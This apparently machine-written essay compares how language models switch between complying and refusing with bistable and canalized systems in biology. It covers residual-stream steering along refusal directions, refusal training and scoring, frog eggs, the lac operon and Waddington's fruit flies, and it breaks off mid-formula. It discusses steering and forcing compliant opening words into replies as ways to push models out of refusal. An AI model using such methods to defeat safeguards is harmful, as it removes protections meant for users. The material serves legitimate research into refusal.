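# Bistability and canalization as models of how language models comply or refuse

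## Refusal in language models and the meaning of bistability

A language model is a program that continues text, and a chat assistant is a language model that developers have trained to answer people. When a user sends an assistant a questionable request, the model usually either complies or refuses. A small change of wording can be enough to change which it does. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives two prompts that ask for the same figures on igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the first, a dry engineering question, but replied to the second, which was worded slightly more suspiciously, with a one-line apology.

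In biology, a system is bistable if it has two stable states under the same conditions and which one it is in depends on its history. A light switch, for example, stays in the position it was last put in. A process is canalized if it reaches the same outcome despite disturbances, as when embryos of one species develop much the same body despite differences in temperature and genes. Many systems that switch abruptly are neither bistable nor canalized. They have a steep threshold but no memory, like a doorbell that rings only while someone presses it hard enough.

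The three descriptions of refusal have different practical consequences. If refusal is bistable, a brief push could leave a model complying long after the push ends. If it is a plain threshold, the effect ends with the push. If it is canalized, most pushes have no effect.

### How a transformer turns text into more text

Most large language models use a design called the transformer. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. For each token, the network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, and revises it through a stack of layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this revision as a running sum, known as the residual stream. Each layer takes the current list and adds two contributions to it, one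 from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately.

The residual stream's additive form makes steering possible. In steering, a researcher picks a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the residual stream vector, and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs. The size of the added vector is the steering strength. A direction is called a refusal direction if shifting the residual stream along it makes the model more or less likely to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports that stronger steering along any of several refusal directions made a model refuse more and more prompts, including harmless ones, and likens the effect to a "single control knob".

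After the last layer, the model compares the final token's activation with a learned vector for every entry in the vocabulary to score each possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary between runs, gives the example of a toy customer-service agent with four possible next tokens. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The software then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It appends that token to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. The model therefore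 produces a refusal one token at a time, and the refusal's opening words are part of the input for every token after them.

The same toy numbers show where a sharp switch can come from. The log-odds of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. The log-odds of denying the request, against everything else, is about −3.9. Under the softmax, adding some amount to one token's score adds exactly that amount to the token's log-odds. If the score for denial rises in steps of 2, its probability goes from 2% to 13%, then 52%, 89% and 98%. This S-shaped curve is the sigmoid, *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), where *x* is the log-odds. It is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, and the flattening at the top is called saturation. Greedy decoding makes the change more abrupt, because it never picks denial until the score for denial passes 2.5 and always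 picks it after that. A steady internal change has produced a sudden flip in behaviour, even though the calculation has no memory of earlier states.

### How developers install refusal and how researchers score it

Developers train a model to refuse after it has learned to predict text. Yuan and colleagues describe two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, they put a written safety policy into the prompt, instruct a model to consult it, and record the reasoning and the answer. A second model filters out unsafe answers. They then remove the policy from the prompt and train the model to give the remaining answers without it. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely.

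In OpenAI's older training scheme, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused. This binary target would push replies towards two extremes whatever the model's underlying dynamics. The newer scheme, used for GPT-5, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for both safety and helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores. Its first stage also teaches three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that points to alternatives. A model trained this way can give intermediate replies, so a finding that an older model switches sharply between complying and refusing may not apply to it.

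The simplest way to score refusals is to search replies for stock phrases such as "I cannot", but this can miss many refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared one such list with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models and found that it missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones. The two human annotators agreed with each other 90.5% of the time, which roughly limits how well any method can do on those replies. Language models do better as judges. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models decline, the model judge matched the settled human label on 95 of 100 replies.

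Judges need rules for scoring partial answers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) had a judge sort replies into comply, refuse or ambiguous, and counted an on-topic reply to a harmful request as a refusal if it left out the actionable specifics. That rule seems reasonable for measuring safety, but it can mislead when used to measure whether behavior changes gradually or abruptly, because replies that grow steadily vaguer will appear to jump from compliance to refusal. The log-odds of refusal, calculated from the model's own probabilities, avoid this problem, but only for the tokens chosen to count as the start of a refusal.

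### Four ways a decision can depend on its input

We can plot the probability of refusal against some input, such as steering strength or how dangerous a request sounds.

In a graded response, the response rises gradually over the whole range of the stimulus. In *Network switches and their role in circadian clocks*, a review of switching in cells, del Olmo, Legewie and colleagues (2024) classify both the straight line and the hyperbola, which rises from the start and slowly levels off, as graded. They measure steepness with the Hill equation, in which the response equals *sⁿ*/(*Kⁿ* + *sⁿ*), where *s* is the stimulus, *K* is the stimulus that gives half the maximum response, and *n* sets the steepness. When *n* = 1, the curve is a hyperbola, and the stimulus must grow 81-fold to raise the response from 10% to 90% of its maximum.

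A threshold response has the same equation with a larger *n*. At *n* = 4, the curve is a steep S, and a threefold increase in the stimulus takes the output from 10% to 90% of its maximum. (The log-odds of the output are *n* × log(*s*/*K*), so the Hill equation is the sigmoid again, with the logarithm of the stimulus as its input.) Biologists call such a system ultrasensitive. However steep the curve gets, each input still has a single output. As a result, the output "chatters" back and forth when the signal wavers around the set point, as Krishnamurthy, Smith and colleagues point out in *The stochastic behavior of a molecular switching circuit with feedback*.

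A bistable system can have two stable outputs for the same input. As the stimulus rises, the output stays low until an upper threshold, where it jumps, and it then stays high until the stimulus falls to a lower threshold. This difference between the two thresholds is called hysteresis, and it makes the plot of output against stimulus a loop. Between the thresholds, both states are stable, and which one the system settles into depends on where it starts. The set of starting points that lead to a state is that state's basin. If the feedback that sustains the high state is strong enough, the lower threshold falls below zero, and the output stays high even after the stimulus is removed.

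The canalized curve is flat over a wide range of conditions. Green, Fish and colleagues (2017) measured one in mice in *Developmental nonlinearity drives phenotypic robustness*. They bred mice of nine genotypes whose average level of *Fgf8*, a gene that directs the growth of the face, ranged from 14% to about 110% of normal. Above roughly 40%, the shape of the face hardly changed. Below that, small differences in the gene's activity produced large differences in shape. Mice of the same genotype also varied more in shape below 40%, although the gene's activity varied no more among them than it did above 40%, so the buffering came from the flatness of the curve.

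Threshold responses, canalization and bistability can look alike. A sigmoid is flat at both ends, so a threshold response looks canalized when tested only far from the threshold. A bistable system also resists small pushes within each basin. Finding that a response is flat in one region or steep in another therefore does little to distinguish them. The more useful evidence is how the system behaves after the input is changed and then changed back.

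### Where a language model could keep a memory

With fixed weights and a fixed full context, a language model gives exactly one probability distribution over next tokens. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that, in the common transformer design, the residual stream at any one layer, taken over all the tokens so far, fully determines this distribution, regardless of how that state arose.

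It follows that hysteresis cannot exist relative to the full context, only relative to an input that leaves out the history. Suppose two conversations end with the same borderline question, but the model refused an earlier request in one and complied in the other. If the probability of refusing the last question differs between them, the same input has two outputs when only the latest message counts as input, but not when the whole conversation does, because the conversations are different. The same is true in biology. A cell's response to a hormone shows hysteresis when the hormone counts as input and the proteins already in the cell do not. If the proteins count too, the cell has only one possible future, aside from noise. A claim that refusal is bistable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the input.

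The memory must lie in the preceding text or in stored activations that the model computed from it. To save time, software keeps two vectors per token and layer, the "keys" and "values" that attention uses to look back. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes this store as an internal state in the engineer's sense, one that captures all past inputs. That is right, but in ordinary use the text fully determines what the store holds. Qasim and colleagues deleted the store in six models of up to 4 billion parameters, recomputed everything, and got the same 30 tokens each time under greedy decoding.

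If a researcher steers a model for fifty tokens and then stops, the cached keys and values for those tokens still contain changes from the steering that are not in the text itself. An effect that persists after steering stops could come from those changes or from the text. Clearing the cache and recomputing it from the same text without steering would distinguish the two.

Bistability also needs a mechanism that sustains the state. Rodríguez-Maroto, Wang and colleagues (2026) state this requirement as a nonlinear positive feedback loop in *Time-dependent bistability leads to critical slowing down during floral transition in Arabidopsis*, a study of how a plant changes from making leaves to making flowers. A single pass through a transformer has no loop, since information runs up the layers and forward along the text. Output feeds back into the model only when the chosen token becomes input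 or a finished reply becomes part of the conversation, so a bistable refusal would have to depend on at least one of these forms of feedback.

"Exactly one distribution" holds only up to rounding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical differences between runs hardly affect probabilities near 0 or 1 but matter between about 0.2 and 0.8, the range where a borderline refusal falls. These differences are noise and carry no memory. If the weights are not fixed, however, they can store history. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) trained a model by two routes to the same final value of a setting that controls preference training, and the route that began at a higher value ended with a worse score for logic (−0.12 against +0.29, over five runs). That route also involved twice as many training steps, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the order of training from the effect of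 the amount.

### Tests that tell the four apart

The table shows how each kind of system should behave in six relevant tests. Graded and threshold responses share a column because neither has memory.

| Test | Graded or threshold | Bistable | Canalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep the input up, then down | Same curve both ways | Two branches that form a loop | Same curve, flat over a wide range |
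| Release test: push, then remove the push | Output reverts | Output stays | Output reverts, if it moved at all |
| Many runs at one setting | Usually one cluster | Usually two clusters | One tight cluster |
| Timing near the threshold | No long stall before a jump | Change stalls, then speeds up | No threshold within the flat range |
| Same evidence in another order | Same result | Can end in different states | Same result |
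| Brief disturbance | Effect ends with the disturbance | Small pushes fade, large ones switch the state | A wide range of pushes fades |

The classic test for bistability is to sweep an input up and then down, starting each new value from the state the system reached at the previous one. *Rate and oscillatory switching dynamics of a multilayer visual microcircuit model*, a simulation of brain cells, follows this procedure. For a language model, this means continuing the same conversation while the input rises and falls. If an experimenter starts each steering strength from a fresh prompt, nothing carries over from the previous strength, and the two sweeps will give a single curve even if the model is bistable.

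A loop can also appear without bistability, because a variable that lags behind its input can trace one even if it has a single resting state. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave an agent a stored mood variable that followed events with a delay, then measured the area between the mood's fall and its recovery. The area was zero by construction without the variable, 4.36 with simple persistence, and 21.19 with heavy inertia. Such a loop can be tested by changing the input slowly. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), a mathematical model of how people take up AI tools, specifies a sweep that is slow compared with the time the system needs to settle. At that pace, a loop caused by lag closes, while one caused by bistability stays open.

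The release test, which checks whether the effect of a temporary push lasts after the push is removed, requires less control and gives a clearer result. A temporary push has a permanent effect on a bistable system if it moves the system out of its basin, while an ultrasensitive system does not hold its state once the signal has gone, as *Inferring Biological Mechanisms by Data-Based Mathematical Modelling* notes in a discussion of bacterial spores. In language models, it is still difficult to tell what holds the state. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), which steered single neurons, found one behaviour that reverted when the steering stopped and another that persisted only through the text already written.

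Two-peaked distributions of outcomes are weaker evidence of bistability than they seem. Hahl and Kremling (2016), in *A Comparison of Deterministic and Stochastic Modeling Approaches for Biochemical Reaction Systems*, simulated a gene whose protein promotes its own production and is produced in random bursts. Medium-sized bursts gave two peaks in systems with only one stable state, and large bursts gave a single peak in a system with two stable states. In studies of refusal, labeling each response as either a refusal or compliance creates two groups even if the model refuses half the time by chance. Peaks can be evidence of bistability only if they appear in a continuous measure, such as the log-odds of refusal, collected over different histories that lead to the same present input.

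A subtler sign of bistability is a temporary slowdown. Just past the point where one stable state vanishes, a bistable system changes slowly while it is near where that state used to be. Rodríguez-Maroto and colleagues found that the level of a flower-blocking protein in plants fell quickly between days 7 and 10, slowly until day 14, and then quickly again. In their simulations, models with a single stable state could slow down but never sped up again. The duration of the slowdown scales with the inverse square root of the distance past the threshold, so being four times closer doubles it. In a conversation, time would have to be measured in tokens or turns instead of days. The researchers present their result as evidence consistent with a bistable switch, and they call proving bistability in a living system a significant challenge.

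Swapping the order of evidence tests whether a model's response depends on history. Bistability implies this dependence, but other mechanisms can also produce it. For example, a transformer takes each token's position into account and may weigh recent sentences more heavily. Stronger evidence for bistability would require the effect of order to persist after identical text is added to both versions.

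The test for canalization is whether a process returns to its course after a disturbance. *Classification of transient behaviours in a time-dependent toggle switch model* distinguishes returning to a fixed state from returning to a path. The usual picture of the second is the biologist Conrad Waddington's landscape of sloping valleys, where a ball nudged up the valley wall rolls back down and continues along the valley. For refusal, the disturbance might be a few compliant words forced into the opening of a reply, and the return would be a refusal later in the same reply. Canalized and bistable processes both recover from small disturbances, so to tell them apart the experimenter has to increase the disturbance until recovery fails, and then see whether the new behaviour lasts once the disturbance is removed.

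## Bistable switches in cells: frog eggs and the lac operon

Biologists have run the most important of these tests on real cells. The clearest results come from the eggs of the African clawed frog and from the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. In both cases, the evidence goes beyond a sharp response.

### All-or-none eggs behind a smooth average

An immature frog egg, or oocyte, can stay in the ovary for months with its cell division halted. The hormone progesterone makes it mature. It resumes the division and then halts again at a later stage, ready for fertilisation. Eggs pass through the intermediate states but do not stay in them. Since the hormone dose varies continuously, something inside the egg must convert it into an all-or-none response.

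In 1998, James Ferrell and Eric Machleder traced this conversion to a chain of enzymes. Progesterone makes the egg produce a protein called Mos. Mos activates a second enzyme, which activates a third, MAPK, by attaching phosphate groups to it. Active MAPK makes the egg produce more Mos. This loop is called positive feedback because an increase in any member leads to a further increase in that member.

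Ferrell and Machleder, whose paper is reproduced in Swain Lab's teaching slides *Positive feedback and bistability in MAP kinase pathways generates memory*, first measured MAPK in batches of 11 to 39 eggs. The batches gave a graded response that rose gently with the dose of progesterone, with a Hill coefficient (the exponent *n* in the Hill equation) of about 1. They then measured eggs one at a time. Each of 190 treated eggs had either more than 90% of the maximum amount of phosphate on its MAPK or less than 10%.

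The average was smooth because eggs differ in the dose that switches them on. At an intermediate dose, some eggs are fully on and others fully off, so the batch looks half-activated. Ferrell and Machleder calculated from the lack of partly activated eggs that a single egg's Hill coefficient must be at least 42. Haemoglobin binds oxygen with a coefficient of about 2.8. At 42, an 11% increase in the dose takes the response from 10% to 90% of its maximum, whereas the batches seemed to need an 81-fold increase.

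Refusal rates can hide abrupt switches in the same way. If a model switches abruptly from compliance to refusal on each prompt, but at a different steering strength for each one, the refusal rate over a few hundred prompts will still climb smoothly as steering strength increases. To measure how abrupt the switch is, an experimenter has to follow each prompt individually.

Ferrell and Machleder also looked for what made the response so steep. When they injected Mos directly into eggs, only one egg in 89 ended up at an intermediate level, so the chain of enzymes could produce the all-or-none response without the earlier steps. When they blocked protein synthesis, MAPK could no longer raise the level of Mos. Many injected eggs then settled at intermediate levels, and the Hill coefficient fell from about 35 to about 3.

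These experiments showed that feedback made the response sharper, but they did not test for memory. Eggs with a very steep threshold and no memory would have given the same 190 readings.

### Removing the hormone, then the feedback

Wen Xiong and Ferrell ran the missing test in 2003 by washing the progesterone off eggs that had already matured. According to Stanford University's *Cell Fate, Biochemical Switches, and Xenopus Oocyte Maturation*, a guide to the Ferrell laboratory's research, the eggs stayed mature for many hours, with their MAPK still active. An egg without progesterone can therefore be in either of two lasting states, depending on its past exposure to the hormone.

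Enzymes in a mature egg remove the phosphate groups from MAPK with a half-time of a few minutes, according to a review reproduced by Swain Lab, so something must keep putting them back for MAPK to stay on. Xiong and Ferrell found that the feedback loop does this. When they broke the loop by blocking the production of Mos, MAPK still switched on in response to progesterone but no longer stayed on once the hormone was gone.

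Ingolia and Murray (2007) ran the reverse experiment in *Positive-feedback loops as a flexible biological module*, adding positive feedback to the pathway that yeast cells use to detect a mating pheromone. With the extra loop, a temporary high dose of pheromone left the pathway persistently active.

### Two thresholds in egg extract

A fertilised frog egg divides repeatedly. Before each division, a protein called cyclin B builds up and activates an enzyme, Cdc2, which drives the cell into mitosis, when it separates its chromosomes. Active Cdc2 switches on an enzyme that activates it and switches off an enzyme that inhibits it, which creates two positive feedback loops.

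According to *The bistable mitotic switch in fission yeast*, theorists proposed in 1993 that these transitions are irreversible because the system is bistable. If so, a cell should need more cyclin to enter mitosis than to stay in it. A rival model had a single threshold and explained the cycle by delayed negative feedback. Experimenters already knew that mitosis starts above a certain level of cyclin, but both models predicted that.

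In *Hysteresis drives cell-cycle transitions in Xenopus laevis egg extracts*, Sha, Moore and colleagues (2003) tried to decide between the two. They crushed frog eggs to make an extract that still goes through the cycle in a test tube. To control the cyclin concentration, they stopped the extract from making new proteins and added a form of cyclin B that it could not break down. Extracts entered mitosis only above a threshold between 32 and 40 nanomolar (nM) of cyclin. Once in mitosis, they left it only below a threshold between 16 and 24 nM. At 24 and 32 nM, an extract stayed in whichever state it started in.

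This comparison had a possible flaw. Sha and colleagues had blocked protein production an hour later in the extracts that were already in mitosis, and some other protein made during that hour could have lowered the threshold. They repeated the measurement with the block applied at the same time in both cases. They report, without showing the data, that the threshold for leaving mitosis was still two to three times lower than the threshold for entering it.

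Their extracts also slowed down near the threshold, as a bistable system should. Mitosis began 60 minutes after they added 40 nM of cyclin, 45 minutes after 50 nM, and 30 minutes after 60 nM or more. Earlier researchers had reported a delay that did not depend on the concentration. Sha and colleagues explain that the effect is noticeable only within about 20 nM of the threshold.

Joseph Pomerening and others in Ferrell's laboratory found the same pattern in the same year. In their extracts, Cdc2 switched on at about 70 nM of cyclin and off at about 40 nM, according to Stanford University's *Bistable Switches and Cell Cycle Oscillations*. These thresholds differ from those of Sha and colleagues, perhaps because cyclin preparations vary in potency. One of Sha's batches triggered mitosis at 19 nM. In both studies, the threshold for switching on is a little under twice the threshold for switching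 off.

A switch that works in a test tube may matter less in the animal. According to the same Stanford guide, intact frog embryos need the bistable trigger for their first division cycle after fertilisation but not for cycles 2 to 12.

### The lac operon

The lac operon is a group of three *E. coli* genes for taking up and digesting lactose, the sugar in milk. A repressor protein keeps the genes mostly off until a molecule called an inducer disables the repressor. One gene codes for permease, a protein that brings lactose and similar molecules into the cell. Experimenters often use TMG, an inducer that permease imports but the cell cannot digest. A cell with more permease takes in more TMG, which causes it to make more permease.

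In 1957, four decades before the work on single frog eggs, Novick and Weiner found a similarly misleading average in bacteria. As *Tunable recombinant protein expression in E. coli* recounts, a culture that appeared partly induced could be a mixture of fully induced and uninduced cells. Maloney and Rotman later confirmed that the amount of inducer affected how many cells were on, rather than how active the genes were in each cell.

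Ozbudak, Thattai and colleagues (2004), in *Multistability in the lactose utilization network of Escherichia coli*, measured the memory directly. They gave the bacteria a gene for a green fluorescent protein under the same control as the lac genes, so a cell's brightness showed how active the operon was. They grew one culture overnight in 1,000 micromolar (µM) TMG, which switched every cell on, and another without TMG. They moved cells from both cultures into media with various fixed amounts of TMG, waited 20 hours, and measured about 1,000 cells for each condition.

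Without glucose, uninduced cells switched on only above 30 µM TMG, and induced cells switched off only below 3 µM. Between those concentrations, a cell's state depended on its history. Induced cells were more than 100 times as bright as uninduced ones, and no cells had intermediate brightness. The researchers ruled out two other explanations by keeping the cultures too sparse for the bacteria to use up the TMG or glucose, and by checking with a red fluorescent protein that the operon's other regulator did not depend on the cells' history.

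They then weakened the switch without cutting the feedback loop. They added small rings of DNA containing extra binding sites for the repressor, which left less of it to act on the lac genes. In normal cells, the operon is about 170 times as active with the repressor fully disabled as with it fully working. Their mathematical model predicted that bistability would disappear if this ratio fell below 9. At a ratio of 50, cells still jumped from off to on. At a ratio of 5, the brightness of the whole population rose smoothly with TMG, with a Hill coefficient of about 6. The feedback was still there and the response was still steep, but the cells no longer formed two groups. (The published measurements of these altered strains start only from uninduced cells, so the loss of memory is an inference from the single group and the model.)

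Whether the operon is bistable also depends on what switches it on. *Bistability of the lac operon during growth of Escherichia coli on lactose* (2007) notes that neither early nor recent experiments found bistability in bacteria growing on lactose alone, the sugar the operon exists to digest. A companion review with the same main title as the first, *Tunable recombinant protein expression in E. coli*, gives a likely reason: fast import with slow digestion produces all-or-none switching, while slow import with fast digestion produces a graded response. The review also cites a conflicting experiment in which a different strain was bistable on lactose. Since the same circuit can respond differently to different inducers, a language model found to be bistable under steering would not necessarily be bistable under ordinary prompts.

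### A minimal equation for a switch with memory

One equation reproduces all of these behaviours. It is a simplified model of the feedback loop, with no numbers fitted to either cell:

d*x*/d*t* = *s* + β*x*²/(1 + *x*²) − *x*

Here *x* is the amount of the self-sustaining protein, such as Mos or the permease, and the left-hand side is its rate of change. The input *s* is production caused by the outside signal. The middle term is production caused by the protein itself. It follows a Hill curve with *n* = 2 and levels off at β, the strength of the feedback. The last term is removal, which is proportional to the amount present. All quantities are in scaled units.

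In a steady state, production equals removal, so d*x*/d*t* = 0 and

*s* = *x* − β*x*²/(1 + *x*²).

This formula gives the input *s* needed to hold the protein at each level *x*. If the required input always rises with *x*, each value of *s* has exactly one steady state. If it rises, falls and rises again, some values of *s* have three. The slope of the formula is 1 − 2β*x*/(1 + *x*²)², and 2*x*/(1 + *x*²)² reaches its maximum of about 0.65 at *x* = 1/√3, or about 0.58. The slope can therefore become negative only if β exceeds 8/(3√3), or about 1.54.

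One extra unit of protein increases removal by one unit, and it also increases production through the feedback. If the extra production is always smaller than the extra removal, any deviation dies away and there is only one stable state. Two stable states become possible when the extra production exceeds the extra removal at some protein level.

At β = 1.8, the slope is zero at *x* ≈ 0.35 and *x* ≈ 0.89, and putting these values into the formula gives thresholds of *s* ≈ 0.154 and *s* ≈ 0.094. As the input rises from zero, *x* rises gradually to 0.35, then jumps to 1.25 when *s* passes the upper threshold. As the input falls again, *x* stays high until *s* drops below the lower threshold, then falls from 0.89 to 0.12. At an input between the thresholds, such as *s* = 0.12, the protein can stay at 0.17 or at 1.13. A third steady state, at 0.62, is unstable and marks the border between the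 two basins. A system that starts just below 0.62 falls to the lower state, and one that starts just above it rises to the higher one.

With stronger feedback, the system can stay on even after the input is removed completely. At *s* = 0, one steady state is *x* = 0, and any others must satisfy *x*² − β*x* + 1 = 0, which has two separate solutions only if β is greater than 2. At β = 2.2, for example, an input above about 0.121 switches the system on, and if the input then drops to zero, *x* settles at 1.56. Switching it off would take an input of about −0.105, which is impossible if *s* is an amount of hormone. The mature egg behaves like this after its progesterone is gone, while the lac operon with TMG behaves like the case of β = 1.8, with both thresholds above zero.

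### Why steepness is not enough

Suppose the protein does not affect its own production, which depends only on the input through a function *f*(*s*). Then d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*s*) − *x*, and the only steady state is *x* = *f*(*s*), even if *f* has a Hill coefficient of 4,000.

Experiments also indicate that bistability requires the positive feedback loop. *E. coli* mutants that cannot import the inducer lack this feedback and have only one steady state, as *Relatively slow stochastic gene-state switching in the presence of positive feedback* explains. Two inhibitions can also form the loop, because a protein that suppresses its own suppressor promotes itself. *Validation of a model of the GAL regulatory system via robustness analysis*, a study of how yeast processes galactose, states the general rule that multiple stable states require a positive loop or a double-negative one.

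A feedback loop does not guarantee two stable states, however. If the feedback term in the equation is β*x*/(1 + *x*), a hyperbola with *n* = 1, there is only one steady state for any positive input, however large β is. The hyperbola is steepest at zero, so even a trace of protein sets off the feedback and the system has no stable off state. The *x*² term is nearly flat near zero, which lets the system stay off when the signal is small. The feedback must also be strong enough. At β = 1.5, just under the limit for bistability, *x* rises up to 39 times as fast as *s*, but it follows the same curve when *s* is lowered. An experimenter who only raised the input would have trouble telling this system from a bistable one.

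A switch works only if the cell keeps production and removal in balance. The Ferrell laboratory's calculations, reported by Stanford University, suggest that a switch with a single loop still works if the amount of the opposing enzyme changes by up to about 30%, compared with about 300% for a switch with two loops like those around Cdc2.

### How noise flips a switch

In the equation, a system between its thresholds stays in its state forever. Real cells make and destroy molecules at random, and enough of these chance events in a row can move a cell from one basin to the other. Strictly speaking, both states are therefore temporary, as *Is Transcriptional Regulation of Metabolic Pathways an Optimal Strategy for Fitness?* points out, although the time before a spontaneous switch varies enormously.

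That time depends on the distance to the border. At β = 1.8 and *s* = 0.12, a cell in the low state has to gain 0.45 units of protein by chance to switch on. At *s* = 0.15, just below the threshold, it has to gain only 0.13. In Ozbudak and colleagues' bacteria, more cells left their original state when the TMG concentration was closer to either threshold. After 20 hours at 18 µM, a culture that had started with every cell off contained both on and off cells. The researchers had to define a threshold as the concentration at which fewer than 5% of cells were still in their starting state. A threshold defined this way depends partly on how long the experimenter waits, and a longer wait would make the hysteresis loop look narrower.

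At the other extreme, the frog egg's states are far enough apart that noise does not flip it back and forth, according to Stanford University. In a language model, the nearest equivalent of this noise is the random choice of tokens. A model could occasionally slip from refusing to complying with no change in the input and still be bistable, but a state that rarely lasted more than a few tokens would hardly count as memory.

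### The standard of proof

The biologists who established bistability held the input at one value and started the system from each of its two states. They waited much longer than any temporary effect of the starting state should have lasted, and they studied single cells or extracts uniform enough to behave like a single cell. A difference between the two histories showed only that the system had a memory. To test what maintained it, Xiong and Ferrell broke the feedback loop they believed was responsible. The memory disappeared, but the initial response remained.

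Refusal would show memory if conversations with opposite histories but the same final request produced a lasting difference in refusal, measured separately for each prompt. To show that this memory is in the model's own earlier replies, an experimenter would have to replace those replies with neutral ones and find that the difference disappears.

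## Canalization in fruit-fly development

Waddington introduced the term canalization in 1942, arguing that natural selection adjusts development to produce "one definite end-result regardless of minor variations in conditions". As Green and colleagues recount, normal animals of a species look much alike, while mutants with a major defect tend to vary more. This suggests that normal development has a buffer that severe mutations damage.

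In the landscape Waddington drew in 1957, each valley is a route that a developing tissue can take, and each fork is a choice between routes. A second drawing, reproduced in *Classification of transient behaviours in a time-dependent toggle switch model*, shows the landscape from below, where genes pull on the surface through ropes. Because many ropes hold the surface in shape, a change to one gene may hardly alter the valleys.

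### Flies that no longer needed the heat

A fruit fly's wing has long veins joined by short crossveins. In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, Waddington (1953) started with a wild strain from Edinburgh whose crossveins were always complete under normal conditions. He kept roughly day-old pupae at 40 °C for four hours. Of the 2,213 adults that emerged, 34% had a broken or missing rear crossvein.

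Waddington bred two lines from these flies, giving both the heat shock in every generation. In one line he bred only from flies with a broken crossvein, and in the other only from flies with an intact one. From the fifth generation he shocked only pupae aged 21 to 23 hours, the most sensitive age. In the first line, the share of shocked flies with a broken crossvein was 62% in the fifth generation, 80% in the eleventh and 97% in the twenty-third. In the second line, it fell to 7% by the sixteenth generation, then rose and fell again for reasons he could not explain.

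In each generation, he also raised some pupae from the first line without heat. None developed the trait until generation 14, when a few did. (His earlier note, *Selection of the genetic basis of an acquired character* (1951), puts this at generation 12.) By generation 16, 1–2% of unshocked flies had the trait. Breeding from the flies that had it eventually produced four lines in which 67% to 95% of flies had the trait at an ordinary 25 °C. Waddington used the term genetic assimilation for this process, in which a response to heat became an inherited trait.

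The effect outlasted the heat because Waddington had chosen the unshocked flies' parents, so these flies had different genes from the original strain. The result resembles that of a release test on a bistable switch, but the unshocked flies had never been in a different state themselves. The counterpart in a language model would be further training, which changes the weights, rather than a push during a conversation.

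### Hidden variation and a threshold

Waddington thought that selection had deepened a new valley leading to the broken crossvein. His crosses between lines showed that many genes contributed to the trait, and he suggested that their effects add up. Flies of the original strain carried some of these genes, but never enough to pass a threshold.

Later geneticists argued that the threshold explains the result without any canalization. Heat lowers the threshold, so selection can pick out flies with more of the contributing genes. After enough generations, some flies pass even the normal threshold.

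A rough calculation supports them. Suppose the flies' genetic totals follow a bell curve of constant width. In generation 16, 85% of shocked flies and 1–2% of unshocked flies had the trait, which puts the two thresholds a little over three standard deviations apart. Given 34% among shocked flies at the start, the same gap predicts one affected fly in several thousand without heat, few enough to miss. (The change in the timing of the shock makes this approximate.)

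Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025), in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, repeated Waddington's design with a different trait, extra wing veins. In a population they had mixed from four inbred lines, extra veins persisted without heat from the eighth generation on. The trait also evolved when they selected for it without ever applying heat. Their genetic analysis traced both results mainly to variants the flies already had in many genes. An earlier rerun by Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues, described on the blog Genes to Genomes, found that new mutations can also drive assimilation. Both findings can be explained without assuming that selection made development more stable around the new trait.

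### Weakening one protein

Better evidence for a buffer would come from damaging it and seeing variation increase. In *Hsp90 as a capacitor for morphological evolution*, Rutherford and Lindquist (1998) used mutations or drugs to impair Hsp90, a protein that helps certain other proteins keep their working shape, in fruit flies. Abnormalities appeared in nearly every part of the adult body, and the kind of abnormality depended on the fly's genetic background. The flies had evidently carried many gene variants that had no visible effect while Hsp90 worked normally. When the researchers bred from the abnormal flies, the abnormalities soon appeared even without impaired Hsp90.

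Some of this variation may have been new. *Evidence for an Epigenetic Mechanism by which Hsp90 Acts as a Capacitor* (2002) reports similar abnormalities in flies that were almost genetically identical, and attributes them to heritable changes other than changes in the DNA sequence. Other researchers later found that Hsp90 also helps suppress transposons, pieces of DNA that move around the genome and cause mutations. An increase in variation after damage to a suspected buffer can therefore come from the damage itself.

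### Robust to what, and returning to what

Anyone claiming canalization has to specify which disturbance is being buffered. Pélabon (2010) distinguishes genetic canalization, which buffers differences in genes, from environmental canalization, which buffers differences in surroundings. Resistance to chance events within a single individual is called developmental stability. An animal could have one of these without the others. In a language model, altered weights roughly correspond to mutations, and altered prompts or activations to a changed environment.

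Waddington called the return to a developmental path homeorhesis, as opposed to homeostasis, the return to a fixed state. An embryo disturbed by an hour of cold should rejoin its path at a later point than the one where it left. According to *Canalization of Gene Expression and Domain Shifts in the Drosophila Blastoderm*, biologists long neglected to study this idea in real embryos because they lacked molecular measurements. Its sequel, *Mechanisms of gap gene expression canalization in the Drosophila blastoderm*, reports that the research group has since found canalization at the molecular level, in the genes that divide the fly embryo into segments.

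### Measuring canalization

The basic measure is sensitivity, the change in outcome divided by the size of the disturbance. The lower it is, the more canalized the process. Variation in the outcome alone is not enough, because animals raised in constant conditions may look alike without any buffering. For small disturbances,

variation in outcome ≈ sensitivity × variation in disturbance,

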